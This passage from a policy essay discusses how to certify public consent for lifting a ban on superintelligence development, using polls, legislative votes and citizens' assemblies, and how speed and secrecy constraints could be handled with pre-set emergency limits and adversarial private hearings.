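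Public support is just as hard to certify. The institute's own 2025 poll found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. A later poll could justify lifting the ban, but Fathom's result on international cooperation shows how much a question's wording can change the answer. Groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Such endorsements can't substitute for public support, because nobody elected these groups to consent on the public's behalf.

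A vote in Congress, perhaps after a citizens' assembly had reported, would be a better test than a poll because voters could punish legislators for how they voted. It would still represent only Americans. Pamuk (2022) argues in *Politics and expertise* that the people who bear the risks of dangerous research must have a say in it. Superintelligence could endanger everyone, but a worldwide referendum is hardly realistic. The certifier could at least require approval from the legislatures of many countries, though each would then have a reason to bargain over its vote.

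### Speed and secrecy

Public control takes time. Frazier's council would need three months of training before it chose anything, and it took seven years to restore the benzene limit. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a short adversarial hearing but not for recruiting and training a new assembly, so the members would have to be in place already.

Landemore suggests that AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. Online discussions between people would then improve the draft, and national assemblies and a global one could later replace it. She admits that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models would add their own biases. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found some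 models more secular or individualist than any of those societies. A fast consultation is better than none, but a draft written by a few companies' models would be a poor basis for regulating those companies.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that a citizens' assembly is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes specialist knowledge and speed. The assembly could instead set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they kept to them. Under such rules, officials could have switched off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 but would have had to defend the decision to a public body later.

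Secrecy mainly affects the estimate of p. Citizens can discuss how much delay they would accept to avoid a given risk without seeing Anthropic's code. But the evidence for p may include trade secrets or instructions for an attack, so the authority would sometimes have to hear it in private.

Secret hearings are dangerous when only one side is present. The US court that supervises intelligence surveillance first approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, after hearing only from the government. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which heard both sides, ruled that the law had never allowed it. Congress then told the surveillance court to appoint outside experts with security clearance in important new cases, unless the court found this inappropriate. An AI authority could do the same by giving an independent scientist access to the model and the duty to argue against the lab. The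 scientist should also be able to tell a congressional committee privately if the authority ignores them.
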